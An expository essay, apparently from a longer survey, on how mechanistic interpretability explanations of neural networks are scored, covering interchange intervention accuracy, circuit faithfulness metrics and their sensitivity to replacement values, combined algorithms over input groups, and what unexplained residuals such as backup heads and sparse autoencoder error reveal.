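Their network had two hidden layers of three neurons. They tested two of the algorithms on it, and both achieved perfect IIA, under a total of 159 different alignment maps. They then started from circuits instead and found 85 that computed XOR correctly with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit's neurons could be read as logical steps in about 536 consistent ways on average.

Larger networks allowed more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to about 910,000, and the median number of perfect maps rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect map. Networks that had to compute several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, but multiple explanations still occurred.

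These are toy networks, and nobody can do the same count for a language model, though Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Having several explanations may not always be bad, since any of them will do if we only need to predict or control the network. But they describe different intermediate steps, so someone who wants to know which steps the network takes needs evidence beyond the score. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity can decide between the explanations, because it would be odd to reject an entirely different one merely because it involves one more neuron.

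Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, avoid part of the problem by asking whether two networks work in the same way, without specifying how they work. They make variants of each network by altering components that don't affect the behaviour, and check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. To test the method, they wrote six procedures for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once, and built 100 networks for each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.43 between networks that sorted the list in different ways, and 0.01 between networks that sorted and networks that counted.

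Real differences between algorithms can therefore be detectable even when a test of outputs would miss them. But the method has its own assumptions. It compares activations only up to a linear transformation, and for a trained language model it relies on earlier work to identify the components that don't matter.

### Replacing the signals outside a circuit

Researchers who test a circuit by overwriting the signals from the rest of the network have to choose the replacement values. The common choices are zeros, averages over many prompts, and values from another prompt (resampling).

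Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed how much this matters for the best-known circuit in a language model, which performs indirect-object identification in GPT-2 small. The circuit's discoverers measured how far the network's logit for the right name exceeds its logit for the wrong one. The circuit alone recovered 87% of this difference when they replaced the output of whole components with averages and treated each position in the sentence separately.

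When Miller and colleagues replaced the signals on individual connections instead of whole components, the score rose substantially. When they also treated each position separately, the median went well above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full network did. This was worrying because that version of the test is closest to the original description of the circuit. Replacing signals with resampled values gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, and overwriting every position in the sentence also lowered the score. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below zero.

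The score also depended on the method of averaging. Suppose the full network's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. If we average the logit differences first and then divide, the circuit recovers 100%. If we divide first, we get 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. The reported 87% was calculated by averaging first, and the other method would have given a much higher figure.

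Some of this variation comes from differences in what counts as part of the task, rather than from measurement error around one true score. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its algorithm was known exactly. One of its connections carries only information about the positions of the symbols, which is the same for every input. Replacing the connection's values with zeros destroys this information, so a circuit must include the connection to pass the test. Replacing them with values from another input preserves the information, so the circuit can leave the connection out. Whether the connection belongs to the "true" circuit depends on whether working out positions is part of the task. Similarly, a test with zeros requires the circuit for indirect objects to include whatever GPT-2 uses to determine that a name should come next. If the test uses averages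 instead, they supply that information, and the circuit only has to determine which name it should be.

### When the better circuit gets the lower score

The October 2026 experiments by Geng and colleagues show that the replacement method can change how circuits rank against each other. If it only moved all scores up or down together, we could still use them to compare circuits. The experiments compared circuits found by automated methods, and also rival circuits made by hand to rule out the search method as the cause. To make these, Geng and colleagues took a known circuit and swapped anywhere from one component to three quarters of its components for others outside it, keeping the size the same.

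They ranked these circuits in the same two ways as the others, by KL divergence and by how well they reproduced the behaviour on new prompts. The second test always used resampling. When the KL score also used resampling, the circuit that did worse on new prompts got the better KL score in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs across four language tasks, and in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs across ten small constructed networks with known mechanisms. Using zeros for the KL score instead could make these reversals far more common. When GPT-2 had to complete a date with a later year, the rate rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, and in those reversals the circuit with the better KL score did worse on new prompts by an average of 25.5 percentage points.

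The pattern was similar for circuits that automated methods had found. These are the shares of pairs in which the worse circuit scored higher:

| Replacement values | Four language tasks | Ten constructed networks |
|---|---|---|
| From another prompt | 18.0% | 8.7% |
| Averages | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| Zeros | 41.2% | 28.9% |

The figures for averages and zeros partly reflect a disagreement between two replacement methods, because the second test always used resampling. A different second test might have favoured different circuits. The figures for resampling don't have this problem, since both tests replaced signals in the same way.

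Geng and colleagues think the reversals happen because a circuit's components normally receive signals from outside the circuit. Overwriting those signals changes the conditions in which the components work, and the change affects some circuits more than others. To test this, the researchers restored some of the full network's own signals in 100 pairs with a persistent reversal. In 96 of them, they found a set of signals that corrected the order, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. They allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, which makes the 96 a little less striking, but in 60 pairs restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough.

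A restored signal may also carry information that the circuit would never have computed, so restoring it is more a diagnosis than a better way to score circuits. "Worse" here means worse at reproducing the network's behaviour, and a circuit can reproduce that behaviour well while having the wrong mechanism.

### What "90% faithful" has to specify

No agreed procedure settles these choices. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) describes the field's standards as still evolving. Until that changes, researchers who report that an explanation is 90% faithful need to fix several of these choices themselves, preferably before they see any scores. Otherwise they can keep the combination that gives the highest score.

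Researchers who report a score need to state which maps the search could use, and why. A score of 90% means very little if the map is an eight-layer reversible network, because such a map scored 100% on a network with random weights. The same score from a rotation could mean a good deal. Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear maps when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant variables linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

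Running the same search on an untrained copy of the network gives a baseline for any class of maps. If the trained network scores 90% and the untrained copy scores 85%, training has added only five points, and most of the score comes from the map or from an easy set of tests. It also helps to test on inputs that differ in kind from those used to find the map, such as sentences with new names.

Scoring a circuit requires a method for replacing the activations outside it, and the right method depends on the question. Replacing them with zeros makes sense if the explanation should cover how the network predicts that a name comes next, while using averages or resampled activations makes sense if it should cover only the choice between two names. Researchers who use a score to choose between circuits should also check that the circuits rank in the same order under other methods.

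Finally, a model's score should be compared with the scores of rival models, tested with the same maps on the same inputs. A trivial model that specifies no intermediate steps can score perfectly at every layer, so a high score is stronger evidence when the model could easily have failed. As in the addition example, the pairs of inputs should be ones on which the rival models make different predictions. Suppose a rotation gives P = X + Y a score of 90% on such pairs, while the untrained network gets 30% and no rival gets above 40%. It is then reasonable to think that the network computes something close to X + Y, and that the remaining 10% needs a separate explanation.

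## How the match varies with the inputs

Two networks can get the same overall score even though their failures are spread very differently over the inputs. Suppose P = X + Y predicts every interchange intervention on an addition network when X is at most 7 in both the base and the source, but fails to predict any of the others. The algorithm describes the network perfectly on 70% of inputs, but its IIA is 49%, because 0.7 × 0.7 of the pairs meet the condition. This network seems to add X and Y first when X is small and do something else when X is large. Another network might get the same score by failing about half the time on every input, in which case the algorithm isn't reliable on any of them.

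### Looking for inputs with an exact match

Early studies looked for a set of inputs on which the match was exact. They used a task called natural language inference, in which a network reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, studied how word meanings interact with negation. "She has a dog" entails "she has an animal", but negating both sentences reverses the entailment. The paper found that BERT, an early language model, at least partially implemented an algorithm for this.

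In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) used harder sentences, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread", which contradict each other. Their algorithm compares matching phrases and combines the results step by step until it has compared the whole sentences. To test each step, they took 1,000 examples that the network judged correctly and tried all million combinations of base and source. They then drew a graph with a point for each example, joining two points if the interventions succeeded in both directions. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network on any group of examples whose points are all joined to each other, so they looked for the largest such group.

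For almost every step of the algorithm, the largest group for BERT contained a significant number of examples. The groups were much smaller for an older type of network, which got 46% of the test questions right, compared with BERT's 88%. The researchers stressed that their explanation held only within these groups.

Each group also had to contain at least one intervention that changed the algorithm's answer. Otherwise, a part of the network that has no effect on the output could match perfectly. If a variable has the same value for every input in the group, swapping it should change nothing, and intervening on that part of the network would change nothing either.

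Pîslar and colleagues consider this approach too rigid, because a single failed intervention breaks an exact match. Suppose 1,000 inputs form 500 pairs, and interventions fail only between the two members of a pair. About 99.9% of interventions succeed, but the largest exact group has only 500 inputs, since it can include just one member of each pair. If interventions instead succeeded within each half of the inputs and always failed between the halves, the largest exact group would also have 500 inputs, but the share of successful interventions (the IIA) would be about 50%.

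### From three numbers to one sum

Pîslar and colleagues wanted to keep dividing up the inputs while tolerating some failures. They first tested their seven candidate algorithms for addition on each layer of GPT-2 small. For each algorithm, they used rotations to search for P in a set of 256 of the layer's roughly 4,600 numbers.

Up to layer 4, the researchers could find X, Y and Z separately, which suggests that GPT-2 had not yet added any of them together. By layer 11, they could find only the complete sum. The scores changed gradually in between, and P = X + Y did better than P = Y + Z or P = X + Z. This is probably because GPT-2 processes its input from left to right, so it has access to X but not to Z when it processes Y.

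The researchers concluded that each of the middle layers represents different quantities for different inputs. Layer 7, for example, might already hold X + Y for some sums but still hold X and Y separately for others. The intermediate scores alone don't establish this, because a layer that held an imprecise version of X + Y for every input could also produce them. So the researchers had to find groups of inputs on which particular algorithms matched the network well.

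One candidate, P = X + Y + Z, which Pîslar and colleagues call the trivial model, matched perfectly in every layer. It stores the whole answer in P and copies P to the output, so it is perfectly faithful but doesn't explain how GPT-2 computes the answer.

### Combining algorithms

A combined model assigns each input to one of several algorithms. In an example from the paper, the combined model adds X and Y first if X is at most 3, adds Y and Z first if X is between 4 and 6, and uses the trivial model for larger values of X. Pîslar and colleagues define the strength of such a hypothesis as the share of inputs that it doesn't leave to the trivial model:

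strength = 1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial model / all inputs)

The example has a strength of 60%, because X is at most 6 in 600 of the 1,000 sums. Increasing strength usually lowers faithfulness. If the trivial model is used for every input, faithfulness is perfect but strength is zero. If P = X + Y is used for every input, strength is 100%, but faithfulness equals that algorithm's overall IIA.

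To find a good division, the researchers draw a graph of the inputs for each algorithm. The line between two inputs has a weight of 1 if the interventions succeed in both directions, 0.5 if only one succeeds and 0 if neither does. The average weight within a group is the group's IIA. The researchers then choose a minimum IIA and proceed as follows:

1. For each algorithm, sort the inputs from the best connected to the worst.
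2. Go down the list, adding inputs to a group as long as the group's IIA stays at or above the minimum.
3. Give the largest group to its algorithm, and repeat with the remaining inputs.
4. When no algorithm can take any more inputs, leave the rest to the trivial model.

The paper illustrates this with sums of ones and twos, which give eight inputs and 28 pairs, and requires an IIA of at least 40%. One algorithm's lines have a total weight of 8, so its IIA is 29% on all the inputs, but it is 45% on the algorithm's best five. The other algorithm has no successes among the remaining three inputs, so the procedure assigns them to the trivial model, and the strength is about 62%. The greedy procedure takes the largest available group at each step, so it can miss a better overall division.

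In layer 7 of the addition network, combined models explained more inputs than single algorithms when the minimum IIA was between 90% and 100%. For example, combining P = X + Y with P = X or P = Y explained more inputs than any of the three alone. At a minimum of 80%, combining the algorithms had no advantage.

### The Boolean results and a baseline

The second task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". X and Y are each true or false, the connective is "and" or "or", and X, Y and the whole bracket may each have a "not" in front. This gives 64 possible inputs, and Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small until it got all of them right. The model could evaluate the expression from the inside out, or it could first move the outer "not" inside the bracket, which turns the example into "X or not Y".

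They looked in layer 10 for several variables, including:

- X itself
- N, whether there is a "not" before X
- X′, the value of X after that "not"
- V, the value of X′ after the outer "not" has moved inside

At a minimum IIA of 100%, algorithms with one of these variables explained at most 50% of the inputs. Combining X or N with X′ raised this to 75%, and combining N with V raised it to 88%.

A simple baseline makes most of these figures less impressive. Each variable has two values, and each value occurs in 32 of the 64 inputs. If two inputs both have X true, replacing X's value in one with its value from the other should change nothing. An intervention that had no effect on GPT-2 would therefore explain 50% of the inputs perfectly. A second ineffective intervention, on X′, could explain half of the remaining 32 inputs, for a total of 75%.

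The interventions on GPT-2 did have some effect. Every algorithm reached an IIA of at least 80% on the full set of inputs, compared with about 75% if the interventions on these four variables were ineffective. But of the perfect-match results, only the 88% is higher than two ineffective interventions could produce. Geiger and colleagues' 2021 requirement that at least one intervention in a group must change the algorithm's answer would rule out the empty cases. The problem is much smaller for addition, where P has many possible values and an ineffective intervention would explain only 10% of inputs.

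A combined model is also tested on fewer interventions, because the minimum IIA applies only within groups. Interventions with the base in one group and the source in another don't count, which excludes about half of all pairs when there are two groups of 500 inputs. The researchers choose the groups using the same interventions they use to score them, so some inputs may fit their group by luck.

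### What the groups have in common

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (May 2026) addresses these problems by also measuring IIA between groups and testing whether the groups extend to new inputs. It separates out a group of inputs in which at least 98% of pairs succeed in both directions, then trains a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to that group.

In the first experiment, GPT-2 small learned to compute "(A and B) or C". The researchers tested whether a location in layer 7 held the final answer and got an IIA of about 78%. The inputs split into two groups according to whether "A and B" was true or false. Interventions mostly succeeded within each group but often failed between them, because this part of the network holds C rather than the final answer. C determines the answer when "A and B" is false, but makes no difference when "A and B" is true.

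We can check this against the score. In the experiment, A, B and C were each true half the time. If the network holds only C in this place, an intervention fails when C is false in the source (half of cases) and the base and source differ on "A and B" (three eighths of cases). That predicts an IIA of about 81%, close to the measured 78%. The network held an accurate copy of a different variable, which the researchers identified from the failures, so the 78% did not mean that the original hypothesis was mostly right. By repeating the procedure, they recovered the whole algorithm and ruled out "(A or C) and (B or C)", which always gives the same answers.

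In the second experiment, Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered questions such as "Who filled a cup?" The hypothesis was that Gemma finds the position of the relevant statement in the list and uses it to retrieve the name. Only 24% of pairs succeeded in both directions. The successful group contained mostly questions about the first three statements and the last one, and the other group mostly questions about the fourth to the ninth. Gemma answered more than 98% of all questions correctly, so it must rely on something besides position for statements in the middle.

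The groups also held for new inputs. When the researchers selected new questions by position alone, the IIA within the successful group was 90%. It was 98% when the classifier used features of Gemma's activations instead. Position is therefore a good but incomplete guide to where the hypothesis holds.

The third experiment shows that a high score within a group can be uninformative. The researchers looked for the part of Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's open model, that represents the language spoken in a city. They trained the alignment map to change the language without changing related facts, such as the country. On inputs held out from training, the IIA was only 14.3%. It was about 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking cities. But replacing English with English should change nothing, so an intervention that did nothing would also score well. The researchers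 concluded that the map did not capture language in general. The other two experiments avoid this problem because C and the position in the list vary within the successful groups.

### Inputs the network gets wrong

Researchers often exclude inputs that the network gets wrong, so that its mistakes don't count against the explanation. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, tested such inputs separately. They asked Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, whether a price lay between two limits, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars. It answered correctly 85% of the time.

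An algorithm that checks the price against both limits reached an IIA of 86% in the best layer and position, and one that checks only the lower limit reached 90%. An algorithm that uses the midpoint between the limits reached 70%, not much higher than its random-rotation baseline of about 60%.

The researchers then tested the algorithm that uses two checks on 1,000 inputs that Alpaca got wrong. The IIA was 71%, compared with 88% on inputs that it got right. They had expected a fall, because the algorithm is always right and so disagrees with Alpaca on all of these inputs without interventions, but they were struck by how high the score remained. High scores also appeared at largely the same layers and positions as in the main experiment, with a correlation of 0.84. They inferred that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on these inputs and may only narrowly miss the right answer.

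The 71% is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the task has only two answers. Suppose the right answer is yes, Alpaca outputs no, and the intervention should change the answer to no. Alpaca then matches the algorithm even if the intervention does nothing. The correlation is better evidence, because it suggests the two checks happen in the same places whether or not the final answer is right. If so, the algorithm accurately describes part of the computation even on inputs where it fails to predict Alpaca's output.

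### Predicting errors on unfamiliar inputs

If a network gets its answers right by using a certain algorithm, we might be able to predict its mistakes by checking whether it still uses that algorithm. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) proposes two methods and tests this idea mainly on Llama 3 8B, using algorithms from earlier research.

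Counterfactual simulation starts from familiar inputs that the network gets right. For each new input, the researchers copy its value of the high-level variable into runs on several of the familiar inputs. For example, in indirect-object identification, the variable records whether the answer is the first or the second name. If the answer to the new sentence is the first name, each familiar run should produce its own first name. The more often this happens, the higher the method's estimate of the chance that the network's answer to the new sentence is right.

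The second method, value probing, trains a classifier to read the variable's value from the activations. If the classifier is confident about a new input, the method predicts that the network will answer correctly.

The five tasks were indirect objects, the price task, naming the country of a city, multiple-choice exam questions, and following an instruction to feign ignorance of the Harry Potter books. The researchers altered the inputs in ten ways that shouldn't affect how to solve the task, such as adding typos or changing the currency. They scored each method by how often it rates a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. They compared the methods with the network's own confidence in its answers, and with a classifier trained to predict correctness from the activations at the end of the prompt. These are the results for four of the ten changes:

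| Task and change | Counterfactual simulation | Best confidence score | Classifier at end of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, Chinese names | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Prices, different currency | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Multiple choice, distracting option | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |
| Harry Potter, reworded question | 0.772 | 0.739 | 0.648 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes and scored 13.84% higher on average than earlier methods. Value probing was usually worse. Counterfactual simulation's advantage came mainly from unfamiliar inputs. On ordinary price questions, the classifier at the end of the prompt scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907, but the classifier's score dropped to 0.627 when the currency changed. The classifier had presumably learned to rely on features that correlate with correct answers in dollars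 but do not cause them.

Another experiment on the country task began each prompt with two example cities from the same country. Llama's accuracy was 89% when these cities were in Vietnam and 72% when they were in Suriname. The best confidence score fell from 0.933 to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation stayed at about 0.93.

The methods did less well on ordinary multiple-choice questions, where counterfactual simulation scored 0.785 and confidence scored 0.810. Huang and colleagues suggest that the high-level model is too incomplete for these questions, because questions on law and algebra share little except their format.

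They also found that variables with a higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, but that this no longer held as IIA approached 100%. Some early-layer variables with a very high IIA predicted correctness poorly, probably because the network computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. We can therefore explain an early step accurately and still learn little about the final answer.

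Counterfactual simulation in effect checks whether the high-level model applies to a particular input, but it needs the network's activations on that input. The algorithm for the price task doesn't mention currencies, so nobody could learn from it that changing the currency might cause errors.

### Explanations that fit only the original inputs

Other studies found that explanations can fit the original inputs well but fail on new ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on tasks such as matching brackets, then simplified the networks' internal states, for example by grouping similar states together. The simplified versions behaved much like the originals on familiar inputs but less so on new kinds of input. They sometimes failed on new inputs that the original network handled, and sometimes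 did better than the original.

A simplified model is a bad explanation of a network if it handles new inputs correctly and the network gets them wrong. This second kind of failure is easy to overlook because the model's correct answers look like a success.

Alignment maps can fail in the same way. Sutter and colleagues found that a map trained on one set of names did poorly on others. Wu and colleagues found an extreme case when they ran their search on a network with Alpaca's design but random weights. Some maps reached an IIA of up to 69%, little more than the 66% from always giving the more common answer. When they changed the prompts, the IIA of these maps fell to 0%.

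The maps for Alpaca passed the same tests. A map trained with limits of 5.49 and 8.49 dollars had an IIA of 94%, and 95% when the limits were changed to 2.51 and 5.51 dollars. Adding irrelevant text before the question, or asking for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No", lowered the IIA by only a few points. The random network's 69% is close to the 71% for Alpaca's wrong answers, but only Alpaca's maps kept a similar IIA under new conditions.

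### Is a good explanation one that predicts new cases?

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues consider contrived alignment maps poor explanations because they don't help predict behaviour on untried inputs. They argue that researchers nearly always need such predictions, since they see only a small sample of a network's behaviour and the tasks that interest them rarely have precise limits. The exception would be a single, fully specified behaviour of one network at one time, for which they find it hard to see what we could want beyond an abstraction.

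The results of Huang and colleagues support this view, since variables that play a causal role predicted errors on unfamiliar inputs better than features chosen without regard to their role. But predicting behaviour can't be all there is to a good explanation. The trivial model for addition predicts the network's answer to every sum, including untried ones, as long as the network keeps answering correctly. The network's confidence predicts its exam answers well but doesn't explain them. And the early variables with a very high IIA seem to describe a real step in the computation, though they hardly help to predict whether the answer will be right.

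The claim is easier to defend if it is about the effects of interventions. A high-level model that describes how a network works should predict what happens when researchers intervene on inputs unlike those they used to find the alignment map. The trivial model also passes this test, but only because it specifies no intermediate steps, so the test must be combined with a measure of strength. Success on new inputs is then good evidence that the model describes something the network does. Failure is harder to interpret, because the network may have switched to a different algorithm or the map may be overfitted to the original inputs.

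The same test applies to models that cover only some inputs. A rule such as "P = X + Y works when X is at most 3" makes predictions about new sums, while a list of the sums on which the formula happens to work does not. The finding that Gemma relies on position for statements near the ends of a list also makes predictions about new inputs. Restricting a model to the inputs where it works may or may not be a legitimate hedge, and even rare exceptions can matter for safety, but researchers can at least test a restriction that is stated in advance.

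## What the unexplained remainder shows

Suppose P = X + Y correctly predicts 90% of interchange interventions on each of two addition networks. In Network A, it fails about equally often for every kind of sum. In Network B, it fails exactly when the last number in the base input is 7, which happens in a tenth of all sums.

In 1,000 random tests, Network B fails about 100 times, always on sums that end in 7. If the failures had nothing to do with the input, only about ten of them would involve such sums. Network B probably treats a final 7 differently, perhaps by recalling memorized answers, so researchers know which inputs to examine next. Network A's failures offer much less guidance, because they may be noise or may follow a pattern that nobody has thought to look for.

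An explanation's residual is what it leaves unaccounted for. These two residuals are the same size, but only Network B's is good evidence of a further mechanism.

### Neptune and Vulcan

John Stuart Mill's method of residues, described in *A System of Logic* (1843), is to subtract from a phenomenon everything that known causes explain and attribute the rest to the remaining causes.

The method's most famous success came three years later. Uranus was drifting from the orbit astronomers had predicted, even though their prediction accounted for the pull of the known planets. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams separately calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to cause the drift. Johann Galle pointed a telescope at the position Le Verrier had calculated and found Neptune within one degree of it.

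Le Verrier later tried the same approach on Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves by about 575 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The pull of the other planets accounts for about 532 of these, which leaves 43. Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan, but astronomers searched for decades and never found it. In 1915, Einstein showed that general relativity predicts the missing 43 arcseconds without an extra planet.

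The philosopher George Smith argues in *Closing the Loop* (2014) that such deviations were the best test of Newton's theory. Astronomers calculated how a planet would move if only certain forces acted on it. They knew this was an idealization and expected the real planet to deviate. The test was whether they could trace each deviation to a specific physical source and confirm that source in some other way, as Galle did with his telescope. Each success made the next calculation more accurate and exposed smaller deviations. For example, astronomers could notice Mercury's 43 arcseconds only after they had calculated the other 532.

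The orbits of Uranus and Mercury both differed from Newtonian predictions in a clear pattern. The pattern alone didn't show that the cause was an unseen planet in Uranus's case and an error in the theory of gravity in Mercury's. Researchers who study neural networks face a similar choice between adding a part to a high-level model and restructuring it.

### Four explanations of a residual

When a high-level model fails to predict some of a network's responses, there are at least four possible explanations:

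- Noise left by training. The network may implement the algorithm slightly inaccurately, because training doesn't make every weight ideal.
- Distortion caused by the intervention. Overwriting activations may put the network in a state that never occurs on ordinary runs, and the failure may come from that state.
- A wrongly drawn variable. The network may compute something related to the proposed variable but different from it. In an earlier example, a location that supposedly held the answer to "(A and B) or C" held only C.
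- A second mechanism. Other components may do part of the work, or all of it on some inputs.

These explanations predict different things about the residual:

| Explanation | Reproducible? | Predictable from the input? | Localizable? | Active on ordinary runs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Not on similar inputs | Poorly | Usually not | Weakly, with no consistent effect |
| Distortion | Only with similar interventions | Sometimes | Often, in the components that receive the altered signals | No |
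| Wrong variable | Yes | Yes, from the right variable | Yes, where the proposed variable should be | Yes |
| Second mechanism | Yes | Yes, from the conditions in which it operates | Yes, in other components | Yes |

A network normally responds to the same input in the same way, so rerunning a failed test shows nothing about reproducibility. Researchers can instead test new inputs that resemble the ones that failed. They can also retrain the network from different random weights, but this is less decisive because the new network may solve the task in another way.

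The other tests have exceptions too. A distortion can be predictable from the input, since some pairs of base and source inputs produce stranger states than others. The best test for a distortion is to change the replacement values. If the residual disappears, it probably came from the original values. A wrong variable and a second mechanism can also look alike, but redefining the variable should fix a wrong variable without adding components.

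### What lies outside the indirect-object circuit

The circuit for indirect-object identification in GPT-2 small is the best-studied example. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, built it from 26 attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another. Some heads detect which name occurs twice, others steer attention away from that name, and three "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. The circuit recovers 87% of the full network's logit difference, leaving 13% unexplained. Geng and colleagues found that it gives the same answer as the full network on 99% of new prompts, so the residual is much smaller by that measure.

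To check for missing parts, Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the behaviour to collapse. Other heads were now copying the name, and the researchers called the eight with the largest effect backup name movers. Before the intervention, four of the eight had behaved much like name movers, and the others had done different things, such as copying both names equally.

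Backups are a problem for the method of residues, which assumes that the effects of different causes add up. Wang and colleagues imagine a network with two identical circuits, either of which can produce the answer alone. A researcher who finds one circuit can explain all of the behaviour, so subtracting its contribution leaves a residual of zero even though the researcher has missed half the mechanism.

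They therefore proposed a stricter test, called completeness, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full network and compared the damage. If the circuit contains everything the network uses for the task, both should get worse by the same amount. The circuit passed when they removed random heads or whole categories of heads. But a search for the combinations where the damage differed most found gaps of up to 3.09, which is large for a network whose normal logit difference is 3.56. These combinations mixed heads of several kinds, and the researchers couldn't interpret most of them. The network evidently uses something outside the circuit that they couldn't identify.

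The same study shows how a small residual can hide a larger gap. The researchers built a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and the "negative name movers", which push against the right answer. Its logit difference came within 0.1 of the full network's, compared with 0.46 for the circuit of 26 heads. The simpler circuit was the better explanation by this measure, but removing heads at random was enough to show that it was less complete than the 26-head circuit.

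The simpler circuit may score well because it omits both heads that help and heads that hinder, whose effects partly cancel. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) describes a circuit for the same task with a logit difference of 3.62, slightly more than the full network's 3.55. Something outside that circuit must therefore reduce the network's preference for the right name. A residual measures only the net effect of everything omitted, so it can be close to zero even when large opposing effects are missing.

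Knowing the circuit also helped Wang and colleagues predict where the network would fail. Since the circuit detects the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should disrupt it. They added a sentence about Mary to a story in which John gives Mary some milk. GPT-2 then gave the wrong name the higher probability 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. The failures were reproducible and predictable from the input, although the researchers did not fully understand what the heads did in those cases.

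Later studies suggest that the variables also need to be redefined. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports the same circuit in the larger GPT-2 medium, but describes part of it as a general procedure for copying an item from a list of options. If so, "indirect object" is too narrow a name for what those heads find. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) compares sentences that begin "When Mary and John" with sentences that begin "When John and Mary". Earlier researchers had pooled the two, but GPT-2 handles them in subtly different ways, so a single account of both could leave a residual that separate accounts would not. According to *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), few researchers had tested circuits on prompt formats other than the original,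 so other differences of this kind may have gone unnoticed.

### Backup heads or counterweights?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, October 2026) argues that components like the backup heads already work against the main mechanism on ordinary runs. Disabling the main mechanism removes what they work against, which on this account is why they look like a second mechanism that switches on when the first one fails.

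Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four language models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the total effect on the answer. The researchers set these core neurons to a range of values on a scale called λ. At λ = 1, a neuron has its normal value. At λ = −1, it has the value it would take on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and λ = 0 is halfway between. At each setting, they measured how much a later component contributed to the right answer. For most components, the results lay close to a straight line:

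contribution = own + γ × λ

Here "own" is the component's contribution when λ is 0, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core neurons. Suppose own is 1 and γ is −3. The component then contributes 1 − 3 = −2 on an ordinary run, which opposes the right answer, and 1 at λ = 0, which supports it. The component follows the same rule throughout, but a researcher who compared only these two points would think that a backup had switched on. The paper calls components with a negative γ counterweights.

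A real backup would stay at its normal level until the core signal became weak enough, then jump. To look for such a jump, Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at λ = 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of a component's range. Of the 81 components that the core neurons could influence, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of these were counterweights.

The scale also shows why disabling a neuron can distort the result. Suppose a core neuron has the value 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner. The halfway point is 4, so each unit of λ corresponds to a change of 1. Setting the neuron to zero means λ = −4, far beyond the values that would remove the signal (λ = 0) or reverse it (λ = −1).

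The researchers could test ten heads in the indirect-object circuit. Seven followed the straight-line rule, and all seven were counterweights. For these heads, "backup" describes only what happens after an intervention. The intervention creates the behaviour that Wang and colleagues saw, but that behaviour depends on a connection that is always active. The other three heads may work differently. The rule also doesn't explain why training produces components that oppose the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative name movers hedge the network's predictions so that its mistakes are penalised less.

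### Errors of sparse autoencoders

Researchers who don't know which variables to look for often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small network that rewrites a list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The hope is that each entry, or feature, corresponds to a recognizable concept. The sum never matches exactly:

activations = SAE reconstruction + error

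Researchers sometimes call the error "dark matter". In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used about 247,000 sets of activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 to test how well weighted sums of the original activations could predict the error. Depending on the SAE, these linear predictions accounted for 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's size and 15% to 72% of the variation in the error itself. Larger SAEs mostly did poorly on the same pieces of text as smaller ones.

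Pure noise would not be this predictable. But the activations completely determine the error, so a complex enough predictor could learn to subtract the reconstruction from the activations and predict the error perfectly. The result is informative only because a simple predictor did so well.

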